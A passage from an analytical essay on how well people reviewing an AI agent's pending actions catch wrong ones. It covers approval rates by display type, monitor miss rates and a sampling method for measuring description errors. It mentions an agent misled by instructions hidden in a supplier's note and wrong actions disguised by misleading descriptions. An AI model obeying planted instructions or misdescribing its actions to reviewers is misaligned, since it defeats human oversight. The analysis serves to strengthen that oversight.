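In one failed task, the agent had to sort unread mail into three folders in a set order. It made 29 calls, created the same three folders twice and ran out of time. A reviewer shown "Creates a folder" each time would have read a true description and had no reason to refuse the second set.

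The pass rate can't be converted into a rate of wrong actions. Sonnet averaged 5.7 calls per task, so the independence formula would suggest that 17.5% of its calls were wrong. But an agent that stops too early fails the task without making a wrong call, and Sonnet made no calls in seven of the failed tasks.

The grading is also questionable. Singh and colleagues identified 54 tasks that needed a missing tool or another person's mailbox. Sonnet passed 48.1% of these, though it supposedly couldn't do them properly, and excluding them lowered its pass rate to 28.3%. All eight configurations showed the same pattern. Sonnet did worst on the tasks labeled easiest, passing 2 of 17. A language model did much of the grading, nobody checked its verdicts against an expert's, and each configuration ran only once. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old. It is safest to treat a completed call as very weak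 evidence that the call was correct.

### A thousand pending actions

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 actions and 20 of them are wrong. This table applies the approval rates from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, treating wrong actions like the unsafe requests in that study:

| What the reviewer sees | Wrong actions approved, of 20 | Correct actions refused, of 980 | Share of approved actions that are wrong |
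|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 11.0 | 82 | 1.2% |
| With exact arguments | 8.7 | 98 | 1.0% |
| With restriction and full log | 6.5 | 123 | 0.8% |
| Same facts, organized by consequence | 4.8 | 139 | 0.6% |

Without a reviewer, 2% of the actions that ran would be wrong. Showing the reviewer a short description reduces that to 1.2%, and the best display reduces it to 0.6%. Whichever display is used, about nine in ten refusals would block actions that were correct.

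These figures assume accurate descriptions. If a description makes a wrong action look like the one the user asked for, people will presumably approve it as often as they approve safe requests, which was 91.7% of the time with a short description. The number of wrong actions approved then depends on how many of the 20 are misdescribed in this way:

| Share of wrong actions misdescribed | Wrong actions approved, of 20 |
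|---|---|
| None | 11.0 |
| 2.6%, as if unrelated | 11.2 |
| Half | 14.7 |
| All | 18.3 |

Inaccurate descriptions hardly matter if they are spread evenly across actions, but if they are concentrated on the 20 wrong actions, reviewing short descriptions stops fewer than two of them.

The consequence display has a similar weakness. Its statements were correct in the experiment, but in real use they would come from a monitoring program, which can miss violations. Hossain and colleagues tested theirs separately, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. If people approved the missed cases as often as they did with only a short description, the number of wrong actions approved would rise from 4.8 to about 5.5.

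The experiment's mix of requests is a bigger limitation. Half were unsafe, compared with one in 50 here, and reviewers who rarely see a wrong action are likely to become less careful. If reviewers refused both wrong and correct actions half as often as in the study, a reviewer with a short description would approve 15.5 of the 20 wrong actions and refuse 41 correct ones. The halving is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real drop.

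The study's unsafe requests also differed from ordinary mistakes. They broke a restriction the user had set, and in the paper's main example, instructions hidden in a supplier's note had misled the agent. A wrong date or account number might be easier or harder for people to notice.

### Measuring the rate directly

A developer with access to real action records can avoid most of these assumptions by checking a sample:

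1. For each tool, list the required fields, including those that are usually empty, such as the payment's `cancel_if`.
2. Draw a random sample of pending actions, and save each record with the description exactly as the reviewer saw it.
3. Add extra cases with rare fields, and report their results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.
4. Have two people mark each required field as correct, missing or wrong, without consulting each other.
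5. Have them mark every other statement in the description as supported or unsupported by the record.
6. Have someone who hasn't seen the description judge whether the record matches what the user asked for.
7. Calculate the rates of omission and distortion for each field, the share of descriptions with any error, and the share of wrong actions that were misdescribed.

The sixth step matters because a description can match the record perfectly when the action itself is wrong.

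The saved record should also match what the computer runs. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traces a call through five stages between the model and the program that carries it out, any of which can change the call. Because two differently written commands can do the same thing, the researchers use the receiving program's own parser, rather than a text comparison, to decide whether the action has changed.

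If the sample contains no errors, the true rate could still be above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a formula for surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. After *n* cases without one, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*, provided that *n* is over 30. For 300 descriptions without an error, the upper limit is therefore about 1%. If 1% of descriptions were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free descriptions, and a single error among 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

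The limit for each field depends on how many records contain that field. If only 12 of 300 payments have a cancellation condition, and the descriptions include all 12, the miss rate for conditions could still be as high as 22%. The sample therefore needs extra cases with rare fields.

Adding the upper limits for separate fields gives too high a limit for whole descriptions. If none of the 300 descriptions had an error in any of five fields, the upper limit is about 1% for each field and also about 1% for whole descriptions, but the field limits add up to 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their overestimation of risk.

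The formula also requires the cases to be independent and to have a constant probability of error, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains. Three hundred monthly payments to the same studio are close to one case repeated 300 times. A new model, a new prompt or a new field in the payment tool can change the probability, so the developer should draw a new sample after any of these changes.

The people or programs doing the marking must also be able to find the errors. If they catch 90% of errors and find none in a sample of 300, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.1% instead of 1%. If they catch only a quarter of omissions, as one model used as a judge did on clinical notes with its best prompt, the limit for omissions rises to about 4%.

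The share of wrong actions that are also misdescribed is the hardest figure to measure. If a sample of 1,000 actions contained 20 wrong ones, and all 20 were described accurately, the upper confidence limit on that share would still be 14%. A developer could collect more wrong actions from those that users refused or later reversed. Refused actions alone would give too low a figure, because users are most likely to refuse a wrong action when the description reveals it. Giving the agent test tasks with ambiguous instructions would produce wrong actions without that bias, though perhaps not the kinds that occur in ordinary work.
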